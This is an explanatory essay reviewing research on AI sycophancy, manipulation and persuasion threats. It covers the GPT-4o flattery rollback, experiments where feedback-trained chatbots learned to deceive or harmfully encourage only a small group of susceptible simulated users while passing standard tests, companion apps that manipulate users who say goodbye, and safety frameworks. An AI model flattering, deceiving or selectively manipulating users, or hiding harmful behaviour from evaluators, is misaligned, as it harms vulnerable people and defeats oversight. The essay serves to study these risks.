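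Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

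OpenAI did not publish how the update affected use, so the episode doesn't show that flattery had passed the point where it drives people away. Users might have tired of the flattery within months, as Facebook users did of too many notifications, or they might have got used to it. OpenAI also released several changes together, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up reward.

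Developers can reduce this behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

### Manipulating two percent of users

The people who tried the GPT-4o update liked it on average, but the average may not reflect how it affected a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on approval from users simulated by another language model.

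When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the models learned it within a few rounds of training. A therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. A booking assistant told users that failed bookings had gone through, and a chatbot that discussed politics agreed with even the most extreme opinions.

The researchers then made the therapy test more realistic, so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from notes about their character and gave them harmful advice, while it still treated everyone else properly. It could recognize them even when the notes didn't say they were gullible. In one variant, the susceptible users were people who liked red things, while the others liked blue.

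To see why training leads to this, suppose that 98 of every 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other 2 approve only of encouragement.

| What the chatbot does | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
| Encourages only the 2 susceptible users | 100 |

Selective manipulation gets the highest possible score but raises the average by only 2 points, which looks like a minor improvement. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The incentive to manipulate would be stronger in a business like gambling, where a few heavy users bring in much of the money, because each would count for more in the score.

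Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the selective model. Williams and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the training data, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. The examples did improve the models' test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking test, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking people out of booking at all.

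The researchers did not test this on real people. Their susceptible simulated users rewarded harmful advice much more consistently than real users probably would, and the chatbot had a neat list of each user's traits. Both conditions make selective manipulation easier to learn. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations can build similar notes, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has far more ratings to learn from.

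### A middle dose of friendliness

Companies that want people to keep using a chatbot can also make it act more like a friend. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, researchers varied this behaviour in measured doses. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity towards a particular trait:

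h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal activity, v is the steering vector, and λ (lambda) is the dose. When λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. At 1, it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. At −1, it is cold and formal.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They found it most engaging at a λ of 0.5, which also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for future AI companionship. These responses were weaker at a λ of 1. The friendliest model still wrote coherently, so people seem to have disliked the excessive warmth itself.

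This is the clearest chatbot example of a response that rises and then falls. But only five doses were tested, so the true peak could be anywhere between 0 and 1. People may also prefer different doses, in which case a chatbot that adjusted to each user could do better than the peak of the average curve. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were still on the rising side of the curve.

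The effects also changed over the four weeks. The table compares the two friendlier models with the two colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference (points) | Change over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling that the model understood them | +10.3 | Fell for all models, faster for friendlier ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all models, faster for friendlier ones |
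| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Over time, people enjoyed the friendlier models less but felt sadder about leaving them. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The friendlier models had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing.

The researchers also looked for people who liked the model less over time but wanted it more, a pattern they associate with dependency. They found it in 23 percent of participants, but they sorted people by whether each trend went up or down, so random fluctuation would put many people in every group. The comparison between models is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a friendlier model instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. When the friendlier models also discussed emotional subjects, there was about one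 more for every 11 people.

Everyone in the trial had a set schedule of conversations, so the trial can't show whether people would have chosen to talk more. The closest thing to a behavioural measure was an optional goodbye at the end, which took extra time. Forty-four percent of participants said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to the model only once, a month earlier. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation group, so other differences may have contributed.

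### Time with ChatGPT and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that measured how long people used ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice.

People spent an average of 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, or 11 percent more. The gain was modest, but most of the time was compulsory, which left little room for the engaging voice to increase it. The heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes a day.

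People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used it. A breakup in the second week, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

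Other evidence suggests a benefit, at least in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but on most days chatbot users were less lonely after their session than the control group was. A chatbot might relieve loneliness for an hour and still make it worse over a year, and neither study lasted long enough to test this.

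### Apps that resist goodbyes

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user, hold 200 brief chats on each of six apps, and end each chat by saying goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of the replies to these goodbyes were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never replied manipulatively.

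The audit can't show whether designers wrote these tactics into the apps or the models learned them from fiction or from training on engagement. The researchers could still test whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 Americans talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

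| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards (seconds) | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

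Clingy and coercive replies caused a clear backlash. One participant replied "weirdo", and others complained on Reddit that the chatbot reminded them of abusive former partners. But the most effective reply, which appealed to curiosity, caused no detectable backlash. This makes annoyance an unreliable limit on manipulation. A company could test its tactics for both retention and complaints, then keep the ones that retain users without annoying them.

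People who received the curiosity reply did not expect more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a neutral farewell, so enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. Many people who replied to the manipulative messages did so out of politeness. The tactic worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it did not depend on an established relationship.

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is large mainly because people who got a neutral farewell sent hardly any more messages. The curiosity reply added 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in only about 12 percent of conversations in two sets of chats with modern companions. If every goodbye got the curiosity reply, the average conversation would be about 10 seconds longer. Goodbyes were much more common in long conversations, so heavy users would encounter the tactic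 more often.

Nobody in these experiments heard the same trick twice. A user who has heard "one more thing" every night for a month may well ignore it, much as the gull chicks lost interest in the model they saw most often. But a chatbot can invent a new trick each time, and these experiments don't show whether that would be enough to keep users responding.

### How many people show signs of harm

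Trials with one or two thousand ordinary adults are too small to study rare, severe cases. The best evidence on those cases comes from companies' own records. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025 (reported in The Star, 2025).

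| What the company counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Claude conversations that could severely distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Claude conversations with signs that this had happened | 0.048% |
| Claude conversations with a severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users who explicitly mention suicidal intent | 0.15% |
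| Weekly ChatGPT users who rely on it emotionally in place of real-world support | 0.15% |

The rates are low, but with 800 million weekly users, 0.07 percent is 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is 1.2 million. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because one counts conversations and the other counts people. A person who has a hundred conversations a week has many more chances to show a sign in at least one of them.

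Rare events are also hard to count accurately. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two thirds of the first figure in the table. Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings and found that over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The method could also miss cases, since someone who acts on a delusion may never mention it to the chatbot.

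None of these counts shows that chatbots caused the problems. Some people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts will use any product that hundreds of millions of people use, and talking to a chatbot may help some of them. A better test would compare rates of these problems among users randomly assigned to different versions of a model, which OpenAI and Anthropic could do during ordinary product tests.

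Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on over 3 million conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* and found that a few heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. They deliberately included some of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, so their sample doesn't show how common heavy emotional use is.

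OpenAI says it has since trained ChatGPT to recognize distress better and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. TikTok's prompts to stop watching cut teenagers' use by only about a minute and a half a day, so ChatGPT's reminders may have little effect too. The training may do more. The Star reports that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in expert evaluations.

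A chatbot trained only on user ratings would learn to have more conversations that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion. In the most serious cases, Claude had confirmed people's beliefs that they were being secretly watched or had a divine mission.

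## What this implies for threats from manipulative AI

Manipulating people with AI does not always require moving the average person very far. Swinging an election means changing many people's minds slightly, while stealing money means fooling a few people completely. A ceiling on the average response would therefore protect people much better from election manipulation than from fraud.

An average does put some limit on how many people can respond strongly. If nobody moves in the opposite direction,

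largest share moving at least x points = average effect / x

If the average effect of a conversation could never exceed 1 point on a 100-point scale, at most 2 percent of people could move by 50 points or more. That limit would reassure anyone worried about an election, but it would still leave room for fraud. A fraudster needs far fewer than a million victims, and a million people is 2 percent of a country with 50 million adults.

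### Four threats and their response curves

| Threat | The curve that matters | Protection from a ceiling on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Mass shifts of opinion | Average effect across everyone reached | Strong |
| Fraud, or recruitment of susceptible people | Success rate among the most susceptible, as the number of attempts grows | Weak |
| Long-term dependence on a chatbot | Attachment and use over months, among the heaviest users | Weak |
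| Talking a few key people into a decision | Largest effect on one particular person over many conversations | Almost none |

Suppose a fraudster's program writes to a million people and 1 in 1,000 sends money. A better program that fools 2 in 1,000 doubles the number of victims, from 1,000 to 2,000, but raises the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion could not reliably detect a change ten times that size.

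A recruiter for a violent group may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one recruit after n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success in 50,000 attempts is more than 99 percent. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, similarly argues that even a low success rate matters when the subject is criminal. It adds that attempts that seem to fail in testing may still sway more vulnerable people who weren't tested.

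These threats have limits too. A fraudster eventually runs out of easy victims, and banks and platforms block accounts after complaints. Neither of these limits how persuasive the fraudster's messages can be.

Dependence on a chatbot develops over time, so the strongest response to any one message does not predict it well. In the four-week trial of friendlier models, participants grew sadder about leaving the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less, so a ceiling on enjoyment would not have stopped the sadness from growing. The severe cases in company records are also far too rare to affect an average.

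The key people in the last row might be ministers, executives or the staff responsible for checking an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with the wrong goals could influence the judgement of the people auditing it. Experiments on paid volunteers provide almost no evidence about influence on people in these roles, because the volunteers had no responsibility for the outcome and talked to the AI only briefly, while an official might consult the same system every day.

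Important decisions often need more than one person's approval. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning over each member of a five-person committee that decides by majority. If the members judge independently, its chance of winning over at least three is 0.9 percent. If all five rely on the same AI to brief them, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and its chance could be close to 10 percent.

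### An election, worked through

For mass persuasion, a simple product gives the size of the threat:

change in support on polling day = effect per conversation × share of voters reached × share of the effect retained

If a conversation moves support by 21 percentage points, a campaign reaches 5 percent of voters, and 14 percent of the effect remains on polling day, support among all voters changes by about 0.15 points (21 × 0.05 × 0.14).

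This is meant as an illustration and not a forecast. The 21 points come from the open conversations about universal basic income. The 14 percent comes from the later follow-up of the experiments against expert humans, which used a different scale. Neither study measured votes, and the 5 percent is an assumption.

In an election with 10 million voters, the campaign would hold 500,000 conversations and change 105,000 minds, of which 14,700 would stay changed. If all 14,700 people would otherwise have voted for the only opponent, the gap between the candidates would change by 29,400 votes, or 0.29 points, which would decide only a very close election.

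The table changes one term at a time, then two together.

| Scenario | Effect (points) | Reached | Retained | Change in support (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 21 | 5% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Twice as persuasive | 42 | 5% | 14% | 0.29 |
| As weak as a 2016 campaign advertisement | 0.7 | 5% | 14% | 0.005 |
| Only voters who stay in a long text conversation | 21 | 0.34% | 14% | 0.01 |
| Half of all voters | 21 | 50% | 14% | 1.5 |
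| Conversations a month before the vote | 21 | 5% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Conversations on polling day | 21 | 5% | 100% | 1.05 |
| Half of all voters, a month before | 21 | 50% | 40% | 4.2 |

The 0.34 percent is the most the texting campaign described earlier would achieve, and the 40 percent is roughly what remained after a month in the 2025 experiments.

Doubling the effect of a conversation, the share of that effect retained, or the share of voters reached would double the result, so their importance depends on how far each can increase. If half of the voters already agree, no conversation can add more than 50 percentage points, which is 2.4 times the starting effect. Better timing could raise the share retained about sevenfold, and reaching everyone would multiply the result by 20. A campaign that already has a good chatbot would therefore gain most from reaching more voters, then from talking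 to them later, and least from making the chatbot more persuasive.

But the effect per conversation is also the term most likely to be much too high, since votes in a general election are much harder to change than opinions on a basic income. The last row is alarming only if a campaign could hold long conversations with half the electorate and change their votes as easily as their opinions on a basic income.

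### Is a small advantage enough?

Some people think AI could be dangerous without being much more persuasive than a human, because it is cheap, never gets tired and can talk to many people at once. In the election example, 500,000 conversations of 14 minutes each would take about 117,000 hours, which is a year's work for 58 full-time canvassers, not counting the time between conversations spent finding the next voter. An AI could hold all the conversations in the final week, when their effects would have little time to fade.

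An AI can also look for receptive people instead of improving its message. It could approach thousands of people and focus on those who respond. This is best-of-n selection applied to listeners, and it works even if every message is ordinary. Political leaders have gained enormous power through human persuasion, so an AI might gain power by helping a few ambitious people who were willing to act for it. Many equally ambitious people failed, though, so these leaders' success doesn't show how reliably an AI could repeat it.

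A small advantage may matter most where two sides compete. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways it could concentrate power. Rich campaigns and governments might have better systems than their rivals. Or, if everyone has access to the same systems, the companies that build them could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Power could also become less concentrated, because a cheap and skilled persuader would be more useful to a small charity than to a rival that already employs professionals.

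Sceptics reply that other obstacles limit persuasion before any ceiling does, most immediately the difficulty of reaching people. Platforms can require users to verify their identity, and most people ignore messages from strangers. *AI and Voter Engagement* calls the earliest uses of AI in American campaigns "uninspiring", because candidates mostly used it to produce more of the usual emails and texts. Reaching voters remains expensive even though AI is cheap.

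Competing messages are another obstacle. If a rival's chatbot cancelled all but 2 of the 21 points in the election example, the change in support would fall from 0.15 points to 0.014. People may also grow suspicious of anything that sounds like AI, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

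The sceptics have the better case on elections, where rivals answer each other in public and most voters are hard to reach. Their case is much weaker for private conversations. A lonely person talking to a chatbot hears no opposing campaign, and fraudsters often tell their victims to keep the matter secret. Reaching people is also no obstacle when they already use the AI every day.

### Trust built over months

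Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, warned that AI systems might become more persuasive by forming ongoing relationships with their users. Such a relationship could let many small effects add up, or build trust that makes each later message more effective.

Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. If a chatbot moves someone by a points each week, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives from one week to the next, the total approaches

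a / (1 − r)

The total effect of a weekly 1-point push levels off at 2.5 points if 60 percent of the effect remains from one week to the next, and at 10 points if 90 percent does. Fading therefore creates a ceiling even if people never become harder to persuade. But the ceiling could be far above the effect of a single conversation, and longer-lasting effects or stronger pushes would raise it.

The formula assumes that each attempt to persuade works as well as the last, which nobody has tested with long conversations. The eight-week experiment found no sign that effects accumulate, but its treatments were too few and too weak to test whether they do.

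Trust is harder to quantify. Someone who has received good advice for a year has a sensible reason to accept the next piece without checking it. An adviser could exploit that trust by being accurate about a hundred small matters and then misleading the person once, about something important. An experiment that averaged over all those conversations would find almost no effect.

People can also lose trust in an AI, as they did in the quiz experiment after seeing through Claude's case for a wrong answer. Being able to check advice afterwards gives users some protection, but it helps more with a restaurant recommendation than with a pension decision, because a bad pension decision may take decades to show.

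### Advice that people ask for

Persuasion experiments usually test whether a persuader can change an opinion that someone already holds. But many people ask a chatbot what to do before they have formed an opinion. They seek out its advice themselves, just as they are making the decision, so the effect has no time to fade.

Say a manager asks an AI to pick three suppliers from a list of forty, then compares those three carefully. The AI has ruled out 37 suppliers without arguing against any of them. The manager might be very hard to persuade and still choose from a biased list. A ceiling on how far words can change someone's mind would offer little protection here, because the AI didn't need to change the manager's mind.

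This kind of influence is also harder to classify as manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation partly by how people feel when they look back on a decision. Someone who was manipulated feels "played" and can't make sense of their own motives, whereas the manager would probably feel well informed.

Manipulative AI can cause harm that nobody intends. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the larger danger may come after developers have, in some narrow sense, solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. People might then have obedient AI systems but lack the wisdom to keep persuasive technology from distorting their views.

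Simple precautions would help. The manager could ask a different company's model to pick three suppliers itself, or check a few of the 37 rejected suppliers at random. Two models trained on similar data may share a bias, though, so agreement between them is only modest evidence that the advice is sound.

### What AI companies treat as dangerous

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a potential source of catastrophe. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities the company monitors and what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. The original version (OpenAI, 2023) defined four levels of persuasion risk by comparing a model with human persuaders.

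| Risk level | What the model's content can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Persuade as well as typical human writing or a conversation with an ordinary person |
| High | Persuade as well as a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest |

OpenAI would not release a model that remained above the medium level after safeguards. The results of the experiments against expert humans are hard to place on this scale. A model that beats champion debaters in conversation is clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person, but a country-wide change agent also needs an audience. The critical level requires a model that can influence "almost anyone", so a model that could ruin only 1 person in 1,000 would fall far short of it.

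In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked closely, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit the criteria but does not specify which ones it fails. It may well fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since most changes of opinion in the experiments faded within months.

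According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even listed persuasion as a subject for further research.

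That research list still includes parts of the threat to key people under other names. One entry covers a model's ability to undermine its safeguards, including by deception. Another covers long sequences of independent action, including successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information).

OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discusses monitoring, alignment and security but doesn't mention persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

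In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. The current threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, if the change is likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

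Google labels the threshold exploratory and gives no effect size, so it is unclear whether an effect of 14 points in a political conversation would count as substantial, or whether a much smaller effect would count if it applied to millions of people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that randomly assign people to an AI that tries to steer them or to a comparison without AI, then measure both attitudes and behaviour. The experiments also measure how often a model attempts manipulation, which matters for a chatbot that has learned to manipulate without instructions.

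The framework recommends a moderate level of security against theft of such a model because it considers manipulation a relatively slow harm that society can defend itself against. That reasoning fits mass persuasion, where opponents have months to respond, better than it fits the persuasion of a key person, whose decision can take effect at once. Google also treats manipulation as misuse by outsiders, so it requires the safeguards for this threshold only when it releases a model outside the company. A separate threshold covers models that might evade human control, including during internal use.

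### European rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems with subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

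The ban applies to harm to a single person and requires no minimum shift in average opinion, so it covers fraud and dependence better than the companies' thresholds do. But a regulator would have to show that the technique changed the person's decision, which is hard without a comparison group. An AI that persuades by supplying many true facts would probably be legal, however effective it was.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and concerns the most capable models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code's description of harmful manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI and Google both signed, so OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation only a few months after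 dropping it from its own framework.

The code doesn't specify a dangerous level of effect either, and leaves developers to define their own risk levels. A threshold in percentage points would be easy to test but would mainly address mass persuasion. A regulator would need to measure fraud by its success rate among the most susceptible people, and dependence by how heavy users change over many months. Where the threat is persuasion of key people, a rule requiring independent advice before major decisions may be more practical than any threshold.
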